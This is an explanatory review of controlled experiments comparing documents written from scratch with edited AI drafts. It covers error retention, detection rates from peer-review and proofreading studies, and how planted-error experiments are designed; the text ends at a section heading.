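# Writing from scratch or editing a faulty AI draft: what controlled experiments show about errors

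## What is being compared, and when does editing come out worse?

In some hospitals, a doctor answering a patient's message in the electronic health record can either write a reply from scratch or correct and send one drafted by a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. The live pilots ran mainly in the inbox of Epic, a widely used health-record system, and nearly every draft needed a clinician's edits before it could be sent. Radiologists, lawyers and students now start from AI drafts too. In each case, the question is whether the finished document contains more errors when someone writes it without the draft or when someone corrects the draft.

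### Where the errors in an edited document come from

In an invented example, a patient writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy. The LLM's draft reply gives the wrong dose, describes last week's potassium test as normal although the laboratory marked it as high, and doesn't tell her to call if she faints. The doctor corrects the dose but doesn't notice the potassium error or the missing advice. While moving a paragraph, she also changes the date of the next appointment from the 12th to the 21st. The message she sends has three errors, two from the draft and one of her own.

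The missing advice is an *omission*, and the potassium sentence is a false statement. The wrong date is a *new error*, a mistake in the final document that was not in the draft. The *retention rate* is the share of the draft's errors that remain in the final document, here two out of three. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), which includes a manual inspection of corrected machine translations, gives examples of both retained errors and needless changes. In one translation, the machine had changed the name of a piece of software and the editors left the wrong name in place. In others, the editors rewrote sentences that were already adequate and fluent, and each needless rewrite could introduce a new error.

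*Natural errors* are mistakes the LLM makes by itself. A *hallucination* is a natural error in which the LLM invents something, such as a court case. *Planted errors* are mistakes that researchers put into the draft on purpose so they can track what happens to them. Participants in the *draft arm* of an experiment edit a draft they are given, and those in the *scratch arm* write without one. Participants in the scratch arm may still start from a template, as many professionals ordinarily do. In a *crossover design*, each participant works in both arms, on different cases.

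Two tendencies that could lead a competent person to leave a mistake in a draft come up throughout the literature. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the idea to human-factors research in aviation. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first version or figure one has seen. A doctor who reads the draft before working out her own answer already has a version in mind, whoever wrote it. In principle, an experimenter could separate the two by presenting the same faulty text as a colleague's work, which should weaken automation bias but not anchoring. An editor may also miss an error because she is tired or does not know the right answer.

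### The break-even condition

Four averages are enough to compare the two ways of working:

- k, the number of errors per draft
- r, the retention rate
- i, the number of new errors per edited document
- s, the number of errors per document written from scratch

An edited document contains, on average, k·r errors that came with the draft and i errors that the editor added. Editing therefore comes out worse when

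k·r + i > s.

Suppose that drafts have three errors each (k = 3), and that editors leave 40 percent of them in place (r = 0.4) and add one new error in every five documents (i = 0.2). The edited documents then have 3 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 errors each. If people who write from scratch make 1.1 errors per document (s = 1.1), editing leaves 0.3 more errors per document. The *break-even point*, the value of s at which both methods leave equally many errors, is 1.4 here. Editing leaves fewer errors only when r is below (s − i)/k, which is 0.9/3, or 0.30. The editors would therefore have to remove more than 70 percent of the draft's errors, but they remove only 60 percent.

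The retention rate has to be total surviving errors divided by total errors in all drafts, because averaging each document's own rate would give a draft with one error as much weight as a draft with five. And k has to include every error in the draft. If researchers plant two mistakes in a text in which the LLM had already made one, k is 3, and counting only the planted ones makes the edited documents look cleaner than they are.

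The retention rate doesn't matter in two extreme cases. If editors add at least as many new errors as writers make in total (i ≥ s), editing can't come out ahead, even if they correct every error in the draft. If the draft has so few errors that k + i < s, editing comes out ahead even if the editors correct nothing.

Between those extremes, the result depends heavily on k. If the same editors get drafts with two errors instead of three, they leave 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 errors, fewer than the writers' 1.1. In an experiment with planted errors, the researchers choose k, which partly determines whether editing comes out worse, so their finding applies to drafts about as faulty as the ones they made. The calculation also simplifies by treating r and i as fixed. Editors who find many errors may grow suspicious and read more carefully, while those who see only clean drafts may stop looking.

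A high retention rate doesn't by itself show that editing is worse, because people who write unaided also make errors. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), reviewers found errors in the original radiology reports by experts as well as in the AI-generated ones. For example, editors who left in 70 percent of a draft's errors would average 0.8 errors per document if each draft had one error and they added 0.1 of their own. They would still do better than people who averaged 1.1 errors writing from scratch. Editors who left in only 20 percent would also average 0.8 if each draft had three errors and they added 0.2, but they would do worse than writers who averaged 0.5. The error rate for writing from scratch depends on the people and the task, so one can't safely take it from a different experiment.

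The retention rate also depends on how much effort people put into checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same choice mathematically for a task that either succeeds or fails. The AI system succeeds with probability p_a, and a worker doing the task alone succeeds with probability p_w. A worker who checks the system's output finds an existing error with probability φ, then redoes the task and succeeds with probability p_w. A delegated task therefore fails with probability (1 − p_a)(1 − φ·p_w). Here 1 − p_a corresponds to k, and 1 − φ·p_w corresponds to r, because the result stays wrong if the worker either overlooks the error or finds it but fails when redoing the task. With the paper's illustrative values, p_a = 0.65 and p_w = 0.75, the worker has to catch about 38 percent of the system's errors before delegating is as reliable as doing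 the task alone.

In their model, φ rises with effort, but with diminishing returns. The worker chooses her effort by weighing it against what she would lose from a mistake, not what the institution would lose. A worker who would lose little can rationally check very little, even without automation bias, and the institution then gets worse work than before. An experiment with no consequences for sending off a bad letter may therefore produce a higher r than the same person's ordinary work would.

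### Severity and time

The condition weights all errors equally, but the wrong appointment date in the invented message is plainly less serious than the missed potassium result. Suppose that 0.1 of the 1.4 errors in the edited documents are serious, compared with 0.4 of the 1.1 errors in the unaided documents. Editing then produces more errors in total but fewer serious ones. Applying the condition separately to each level of severity solves this problem. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a translation study, counted major and minor errors separately for this purpose.

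An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across letters. If editors leave five errors in one letter out of ten and none in the rest, they average 0.5 errors per letter. If writers leave one error in each of four letters out of ten, they average 0.4, but four recipients get a faulty letter instead of one. The share of faulty letters matters more than the average if the first mistake in a letter does most of the damage.

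Another thing to compare is time, the usual reason for having a draft. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who get the same AI-written brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it, and finishes in six. The second analyst saves twenty-eight more minutes, but Lijo points out that somebody else will have to find the two wrong figures. Correcting a draft can also use up the time it was meant to save. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns of doctors spending their mental energy on "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes".

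Time and errors have to be weighed against each other only when editing is better on one and worse on the other. For those cases, Lijo suggests reporting the break-even point, which is the minutes saved per document divided by the extra errors per document. He uses the difference in the share of faulty documents, but the division is the same for an average count. In the running example, editing leaves 0.3 extra errors per document. If it also saves six minutes per document, the break-even point is 6/0.3 = 20 minutes per error. The draft is then worth using if a surviving error takes less than 20 minutes to put right, but it could hardly be worth using if the error is a wrong dose. Readers can't do this calculation for their own trade if an experimenter reports only the error count or only the time.

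### Three kinds of study

For a fair comparison, researchers need to decide who gets a draft and for which cases, preferably at random. The observational hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* instead covered ordinary practice, where clinicians chose whether to use the draft as a template or start with a blank reply. Doctors presumably use the draft when it is good or the question is simple, so the edited replies might well contain fewer errors even if editing did nothing to improve accuracy. What a controlled experiment can show depends on whether the researchers planted the errors and whether anyone wrote without a draft.

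**Planted errors with a scratch arm.** This design lets researchers measure r, i and s in one experiment, and they know k, at least for the errors they planted. They can tell whether editing came out worse and whether retained or new errors were the cause. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used a crossover design of this kind. Three readers with radiology training reported on chest scans, sometimes starting from the standard template and sometimes from a simulated AI draft, which contained one to three planted errors in half the cases.

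That template shows that writing from "scratch" doesn't always mean starting with a blank page. It lists normal findings, such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung), and for a patient who does have fluid there, that line is false until the radiologist changes it. The experiment therefore compares two texts that both need correcting. This is the right comparison for a hospital that already uses templates, but it can't show what would happen with a blank page. Researchers also can't learn from planted errors alone how many mistakes real drafts contain, or whether real mistakes are as easy to spot. Few experiments have both features.

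Some experiments plant errors in AI drafts but have no scratch arm, so every participant edits. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of them faulty. Researchers can use this design to measure r, find out which errors survive, and compare different sorts of editor. Because it doesn't measure s, it can't show that the physicians should have written the replies themselves. Readers can only calculate the break-even point, k·r + i, and ask whether unaided writers in that field are likely to make fewer errors.

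Some of these experiments have a comparison group, but that group also gets AI help. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians received LLM suggestions for six written cases, either unmodified or with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The difference between such groups measures how much the planted errors harm people who already have AI help. It doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without the help, because nobody in the trial worked without it.

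**Some experiments have a scratch arm and use only natural errors.** The drafts are whatever the system produced, and the researchers compare the finished documents. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested translators in banking and finance. They worked in some blocks with a machine-made draft and in others with only a translation memory, a store of earlier translations, and the researchers measured speed and quality. With enough participants and a careful count of errors, this design gives the most direct answer to the practical question for one system, one group of people and one kind of document. That answer becomes outdated as systems change, because the next one will have a different k.

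Comparing the accuracy of the final texts seldom reveals the retention rate, the share of the draft's errors that survive editing. Usually nobody has a complete list of those errors, and even with a list it is hard to tell which ones were removed. *Beyond Human-Only* compared the total number of errors before and after editing because it was hard to determine automatically whether an individual error had gone. Without the retention rate, equal accuracy in the two arms is ambiguous, because the editors may have fixed poor drafts or accepted good ones with little checking. Only editors who fixed poor drafts would be of use when the system produces a bad one.

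## How well do people find planted errors in ordinary text?

Long before people edited LLM drafts, researchers planted errors in manuscripts, essays and spreadsheets and measured the *detection rate*, the share of those errors that readers found. None of these experiments had a comparison group that wrote from scratch. If an editor correctly fixes every error she finds, her retention rate, r, is one minus her detection rate, so the older figures give a first guess at r.

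### Flaws in scientific manuscripts

Peer reviewers are researchers who know the field and report a submitted paper's weaknesses to the journal's editor. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its results didn't differ significantly from those of the other groups, so the low score probably doesn't come from reviewers treating a test paper carelessly.

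In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious manuscript about a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The 203 who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68 percent didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. The few who recommended accepting the paper found 17 percent of its major errors, compared with 39 percent for those who recommended rejecting it.

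In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues used three papers instead of one, each a published report of a randomised trial about organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. They told the reviewers, all from the *BMJ*, that the papers were part of a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) covers 607 reviewers from the same study. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the first, second and third papers, or 29 to 33 percent.

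Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial described in the paper had assigned people to treatments. More than 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't reject it. The experiment can't show whether careful readers reject papers because they find more flaws, or whether readers who have already decided to reject a paper then look for reasons.

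In all three experiments, the average reviewer named between two and three and a half serious flaws, whether there were eight, nine or ten to find. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions 260 readers who missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, so they found about two each. The papers and readers differ too much to conclude firmly that people find a similar number of errors however many there are. But Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped searching once they had found enough to reject the paper. Someone who stops after finding two errors leaves one in a text that had three, but seven in a text that had nine. If editors do the same, the share of errors they leave in place (r) rises with the number in the draft (k), and a break-even calculation that holds r fixed will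 make very faulty drafts look better than they are.

Training helped a little. After the first paper, some of the reviewers attended a full-day workshop, others got a self-taught package with exercises, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. About six months after that, the averages were 3.37 for the self-taught group, 3.18 for the workshop group and 2.71 for the control group, and the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple testing. Even the highest average was only 37 percent of the planted errors. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat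 better group.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review, reports that reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without, and rates the evidence as low-certainty. Cochrane and Schroter's team apparently analysed the same reviews, so this doesn't look like independent confirmation. Cochrane's figure rests on one trial with 418 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives 418 as the smallest number who assessed any of the three *BMJ* test papers. The control group's score also matches. Cochrane and Schroter's team apparently disagree only about whether a difference of half an error is distinguishable from chance.

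How critically people read also depends on what the text concludes. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest by the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each reviewed one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the no-effect version and scored the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were the same. An editor who likes a draft's conclusion may well be similarly lenient with the sentences that lead up to it.

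Planted flaws may be unlike those in real manuscripts. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* used natural gaps in 119 real trial reports. The answer key came from two experienced reviewers, who judged each manuscript on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome. The journals' usual peer review got an average of 5.03 points right, compared with the 4.5 expected from coin tosses. The score also counts correct verdicts that nothing was missing, so it isn't a detection rate, but it gives no reason to think that reviewers do much better with natural flaws than with planted ones.

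### Misspellings, wrong words and wrong meanings

Any literate adult could in principle find all the errors in a laboratory proofreading task, whereas a peer reviewer needs technical knowledge to see that a trial's randomisation is biased. The main distinction in proofreading is between a misspelling that produces a non-word, such as "teh", and a real word in the wrong place, such as "form" for "from". *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (2022), which reports two eye-tracking experiments, found that people detect wrong words less often than non-words. They also miss more errors in function words, such as "of" and "the", than in words that carry content.

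Readers can spot "teh" from the word alone, but they need the surrounding sentence to notice that "form" should be "from". Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed research on which features of a text make its errors hard to find. Homophones such as "to" and "too" are hard to catch. Readers skim or skip very common words, and they tend to predict a word instead of reading it when the context makes it predictable. Mouthaan and Vitello acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They found so few experiments on proofreading that they had to draw on readability research, which often measures speed and comprehension instead of errors found.

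Finding errors of meaning takes still more work, because a proofreader has to remember earlier parts of the text, interpret them and fit them together. For example, a referral letter might give the patient's age as 54 in the first paragraph and 45 in the third. Every word is correctly spelled and every sentence makes sense, so only a reader who compares the paragraphs will notice. If the age appears only once and is wrong, the reader has to check the patient's record or remember the patient's age to notice the error.

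Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted errors along these lines. They replaced names, numbers and other words in Japanese newspaper articles and judged what a reader would need to notice each replacement. The surrounding text was enough for some errors, but most also required knowledge of the world, and some were difficult to detect even with it. An editor who reads a draft attentively but checks no outside sources can expect to catch only errors that contradict the rest of the draft or something she already knows.

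In the eye-tracking experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were better proofreaders. Reading comprehension, working memory and processing speed didn't predict how well people did, so being a good reader may not be enough to proofread well.

### Does it help to know the text?

The first experiments on familiarity suggested that knowing a text helps people find errors in it, although writers often say they can't see their own mistakes. Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that people working within a limited time caught more spelling errors in passages they knew. In a follow-up, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible flaw from the earlier design and again found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts. Their experiments indicated that readers processed familiar text more efficiently while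 still attending to its letters and meaning. Presumably someone who already understands a passage has more attention left for its spelling.

In a classic experiment, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and proofread it 20 minutes later. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones by other students. But they found more errors in another student's essay if they had first read a correct version of it. A second experiment, with a gap of two weeks instead of 20 minutes, suggested that people miss errors in their own text because they are extremely familiar with it, and that having written it matters little.

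The disadvantage may be small. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* found none in its first experiment. In the second, participants studied their own text until they knew it very well, and the effect was weak and not statistically significant.

This effect would favour editing over writing from scratch, because a writer has to check a text she knows extremely well, while an editor starts with one that is new to her. But the students who benefited from familiarity had seen a correct version first. An editor of an AI draft becomes familiar with the faulty version, and by her third reading she expects to see its errors, such as a wrong date. The experiments also mostly concern misspellings and wrong words, and familiarity could affect how well people notice false statements differently.

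### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the man in the story was Noah. They had read the question aloud, so they couldn't have skipped the name. Psychologists now call this error the Moses illusion.

The wrong name has to be plausible for people to miss it. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure whom God speaks to and whose story involves water. When the question names Nixon instead, people notice. The usual explanation is that readers check whether a word roughly fits what they have in mind, without comparing it in full with what they know. This is normally sensible, because speakers often misspeak and listeners still need to follow them. But it means that an editor can know the right answer and still miss the wrong one. For example, a doctor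 who could recite the correct dose may read past a similar but wrong one.

Newspapers print mistakes of this kind. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 234 correction notices that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published between 2020 and 2023, all for articles written and proofread by people. The largest group, 57, were wrong names of people, places or organisations, such as Washington State for Oregon. Another 29 were wrong numbers with the right number of digits, and 24 were wrong dates. Only four were errors of grammar. These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the newspaper's editors removed before printing or how many remain undiscovered.

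The researchers then sorted 620 false answers from two collections of LLM hallucinations in the same way. In the newspaper, 49 of the 234 corrections concerned a written character with the right sound but the wrong meaning, a number with the wrong order of magnitude, or a wrong unit, compared with only one of the 620 hallucinations. The LLM errors typically put one former prime minister in place of another, or one number in place of another of the same length. A wrong unit is often easy to notice, as when the heaviest person on record is said to have weighed 635 grams. If LLM drafts contain fewer such obvious errors and more plausible substitutions, their errors should be harder to notice than those in a colleague's text. The comparison is rough, because both collections hold answers to questions instead of whole documents, and researchers had deliberately induced 375 of the 620 hallucinations.

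### A benchmark from spreadsheets

What counts as an error is less open to argument in a spreadsheet than in prose, because a formula is either right or wrong and an inspector can recalculate it. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had students inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors, using a software engineering method in which people go through a program systematically, looking only for faults. The students found 63 percent of the errors working alone and 83 percent in groups of three.

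Students working alone scored about twice as high as the *BMJ* reviewers, who were experts. The students had a small spreadsheet, definite errors and only one job. A peer reviewer has to judge a long argument and may notice planted flaws but leave them out of the report, sometimes because they seem too minor. Even with the easier task, a student working alone missed more than a third of the errors. This matters for drafts that contain calculations, such as a budget or a dosing schedule, because people might expect checking them to be almost mechanical.

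### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

Iwamoto and colleagues divide factual revision into detecting the faulty passage and correcting it. *Text Revision* (Hacker and colleagues, 1994) likewise treats detecting and correcting errors as separate abilities. *Cognitive Processes in Revision* (Hayes, Flower and colleagues, 1987) includes a step between the two, identifying the problem, because a reviser may sense that a sentence is wrong without being able to say exactly what is wrong with it.

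An editor can therefore fail in three ways. She may miss a wrong potassium result in a draft letter. She may sense that the sentence is odd but blame the wording, and rephrase it without correcting the result. Or she may know that the result is wrong but replace it with a figure from the wrong line of the laboratory report.

If n is the probability that she notices an error, d the probability that she diagnoses it once she has noticed it, and c the probability that she then corrects it properly, the retention rate is roughly

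r = 1 − n·d·c.

An editor who succeeds at each of three steps 80 percent of the time leaves about 49 percent of the errors uncorrected (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The verification model by Huang and colleagues has the same structure.

The formula is only approximate because an editor can remove an error without understanding it. Hayes, Flower and colleagues observed that revisers who can't diagnose a problem may just rewrite the passage. If the doctor deletes the odd sentence about potassium, she removes the false statement, but the letter no longer mentions an abnormal result. If she rewrites the paragraph from memory, she may add a new error. An experimenter who records only whether the planted sentence survived would count both as successes.

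In most experiments on detection, people don't have to correct the errors they find. Peer reviewers list problems and leave the corrections to the authors. Their scores may understate how much they noticed, because reviewers don't have to report everything. The scores also don't measure how well reviewers would have corrected the errors.

### From reviewers to editors of AI drafts

If editors caught serious errors in an AI draft at the rate reviewers catch them in a manuscript, they would leave 63 to 75 percent of them in place. The lower figure comes from the best-trained *BMJ* group on the third paper and the higher one from Godlee et al. In the earlier example, each draft has three errors and editors add 0.2 new ones. If r, the share of errors left in place, were 0.7, the break-even point would be 3 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.3 errors per document. With the spreadsheet inspectors' r of 0.37, it would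 be about 1.3.

The research also suggests that editors will catch nearly all misspellings, though a fluent AI draft has few to begin with. They will probably do worse on wrong names that sound plausible, wrong figures that are about the right size, and errors they can only find by checking another document. A short course in checking probably won't change this much.

These predictions could be too optimistic, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Iwamoto and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4, an LLM from OpenAI, could pick out the wrong words in newspaper text. It scored 52 percent for errors the researchers had created by replacing words and 17 percent for real errors from the correction notices, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The gap may be much smaller for people reading ordinary drafts, because the study tested an LLM and the real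 errors had already escaped professional editors.

The predictions could also be too pessimistic. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws can stop looking and recommend rejection, but a doctor who has found three mistakes in a letter still has to send a correct one. She can check the letter against the patient's record, while a reviewer usually can't inspect a trial's raw data. Rewriting a sentence may also force her to work out what she thinks is true, which reading it doesn't. But she has other work to do besides looking for errors, and the draft is supposed to save her time.

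Reviewers for the *BMJ* found about three of the nine major errors planted in someone else's report of a trial. They did not write their own report of the trial, so we don't know how many major errors it would have had.

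## How is a planted-error experiment on AI drafts designed?

For a fair comparison in a planted-error experiment, the group writing from scratch needs to start with whatever they would use without an AI system, such as the template in the radiology pilot. If doctors who normally have a template get a blank page instead, they may forget things the template would have covered, which would make the AI draft look better than it should.

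Researchers next choose between two separate groups and a crossover, in which each participant both writes from scratch and edits drafts. People differ a lot in how many errors they make, so a few careless writers in one group by chance can hide the effect of the draft. A crossover removes much of this variation by comparing each participant with herself. But participants who wrote the same letter twice would remember their first attempt, so a crossover needs two sets of equally hard cases. Acosta and colleagues matched their two sets of ten scans by the patients' age and sex and by the number of findings.

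In a crossover, one arm can also affect the other. A participant who catches three planted mistakes on Monday may check everything more suspiciously on Tuesday, including her own writing. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the researchers expected people to use an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, and to react more strongly to errors on easy tasks. If researchers randomise the order of the arms, they can check for carryover by comparing people who edited first with people who wrote first. Assigning each participant to only one arm avoids the problem but requires many more participants.

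### Making the errors

Researchers can ask experts to write the errors, have an LLM insert them, or collect drafts in which an LLM has already made mistakes. Experts know which mistakes matter in their field, but they may invent errors typical of people, such as wrong units, which Iwamoto and colleagues rarely found in LLM hallucinations. Collected drafts are the most realistic, but someone has to find the errors before the experiment starts. Errors too well hidden for that person to find are left out of the answer key, so the measured retention rate is too low.

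An LLM can cheaply insert errors into as many drafts as an experiment needs. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind for chest X-ray reports. They built it to train and test software that corrects reports, but testing people requires the same steps.

They began with a list of error types. Radiologists had marked the mistakes in reports generated by an AI model, which showed the researchers what such models get wrong, and three board-certified radiologists helped to settle the final list of 12. For each report, the method normally draws one type from each of three groups:

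| Group | What the LLM does to the report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Adds a medical device, adds a false finding, or declares a real finding absent | One third of reports each |
| Context-dependent | Changes a device's name or position, or a finding's severity, location or measurement | Depends on what the report mentions |
| Language | Repeats a sentence, contradicts an earlier one, swaps in a homophone, or adds a typo | One quarter of reports each |

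Errors in the middle group only work in reports that mention the relevant topic, since the LLM can't change a pacemaker's position in a report without a pacemaker. A keyword search first checks whether the report mentions a device, a measurement, a location or a severity. Each topic found gets a weight of 1/f, where f is the share of all reports that mention it, so that rare topics are still chosen. A topic in 10 percent of reports has five times the weight of a topic in 50 percent. Even so, the method changed a measurement in only about 6 percent of the training reports, compared with 38 percent for location.

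GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, then rewrites the report. It is told to keep the text clinically plausible, change the meaning and not just the wording, and introduce at most one error per sentence. A second LLM matches each sentence to its original and labels the error, and the researchers check these matches by hand. The labeled matches can serve as an answer key for tracing each error into the finished document.

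Finally, a clinician compared 100 of the faulty reports with their originals and judged that a person or an AI system could plausibly have written 83 of them. An experimenter would discard the other 17, because absurd errors are easy to catch and make editors look better than they are. A plausible error isn't necessarily typical, though. A stricter test would be to mix planted errors with natural ones and see whether clinicians can tell them apart.

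Drawing three error types can produce more than three errors, because the instructions ask for an error in every sentence if possible. One published example has three labels but four errors: an enlarged heart, calcified plaques on one side instead of both, a suspected broken collarbone and fluid around the left lung. Using k = 3 in the break-even condition would be wrong for this report. Another example contains an error that a reader can catch without looking at the X-ray, because the findings place the tip of a breathing tube 4.3 millimetres above the point where the windpipe divides, while the summary still gives 4.3 centimetres.

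Iwamoto and colleagues avoided such contradictions by replacing every occurrence of a word in the article. They also removed about 20 percent of their generated cases, mostly because an LLM judged that the new word meant the same as the old one. If a planted "error" is actually correct, editors who rightly leave it alone are counted as having missed an error.

Natural LLM errors can also run through a whole passage. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues had scientists question an LLM about their own papers. Asked about "BVI noise" (blade vortex interaction), the LLM expanded the abbreviation as "boundary value problem" and discussed the wrong physics. Changing one word in a correct text doesn't produce an error like that. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) came closer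 to such errors by planting each error in the AI tool's plan for a text and carrying it over into the draft, so that plan and draft agreed.

An error taxonomy, the list of error types researchers choose from, also depends on who draws it up. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. They started from 49 labels. The scientists and the LLM developer shared 20 of these, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the developer. A developer working alone would have missed errors such as an answer that got the order of a series of tests wrong.

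### Which errors, and how many

The mix of error types can change the result as much as the participants do, because misspellings are easier to catch than errors of meaning. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* found that noise in the room made only errors of meaning harder to find. Suppose that editors catch 90 percent of typos and 40 percent of false statements. They would miss 60 percent of the errors in a draft that has only false statements, but 35 percent if half the errors were typos. Half the reports in ReXErr get a typo or a homophone, which Rao and colleagues class as human errors. LLM drafts have few of either, so an experiment on AI errors should leave both out.

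A planted-error experiment needs to include omissions. Rao and colleagues write that omissions often go unnoticed, yet none of their 12 error types only deletes a finding. The nearest one replaces the finding with a statement that it is absent, which a reader can see and question. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They caught 51 percent of the cases where the system wrongly reported something and 40 percent of those where it wrongly failed to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Together, the systems missed seven, all of them omissions. The result is weak evidence about human readers, but it shows that a test without omissions can leave out the hardest errors.

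Scoring omissions is harder because people may disagree about what a complete letter contains. The doctor in the earlier example should have told her patient to call if she fainted, but it is less clear whether she should also have mentioned driving. Researchers need to agree on a list of required content before anyone writes a letter and use it to score both arms.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Planting many errors in a draft therefore provides more data, but may understate how often people miss errors when they are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed the effect with pictures of objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did.

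The same seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. With these cases added, about 1 percent of the scans showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary screening. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the settings, since ordinary work also has interruptions. But the researchers argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought they were screening real patients, which would have led them to miss fewer cancers there.

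When targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to call something doubtful a target, so false alarms usually fall as misses rise. Their attention also seems to drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people about their attention during a search and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The rarity of each kind of target may matter as well as the rarity of targets overall. In a game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An editor who meets a wrong dose in every third letter may therefore get good at finding wrong doses but remain bad at finding other kinds of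 error.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports none, even in novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Editing text also differs from searching a picture for a known object. For text, *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* reports what seems to be the reverse: readers of Danish most often noticed syntax errors, the rarest type in students' writing, possibly because they had grown used to the more common types. But that finding concerns the errors people have met over years of reading, not how many documents in the current batch are faulty. In *Human Error*, people compared customer orders with bills, but six of the 12 orders always contained errors, so the study can't show whether the error rate matters. The researchers took that rate from the convention in visual-search experiments.

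A direct test of whether editors miss more errors when faulty drafts are rare would mix the same faulty drafts with either a few clean ones or many. This would take a lot of editing, since showing editors 50 faulty drafts at a rate of 2 percent requires 2,500 drafts. Until someone runs this test, the retention rate from an experiment with a high proportion of faulty drafts is best treated as a possible underestimate of what editors miss in practice.

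Heavy planting also makes k, the number of errors per draft, too high, so the experiment doesn't necessarily make editing look better than it is. Suppose, using the mammogram figures, that researchers plant one error per draft and editors leave 12 percent of them, or 0.12 errors per document. If real drafts have one error in every ten documents and less watchful editors leave 30 percent, only 0.03 errors per document remain.

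### What participants know and what is at stake

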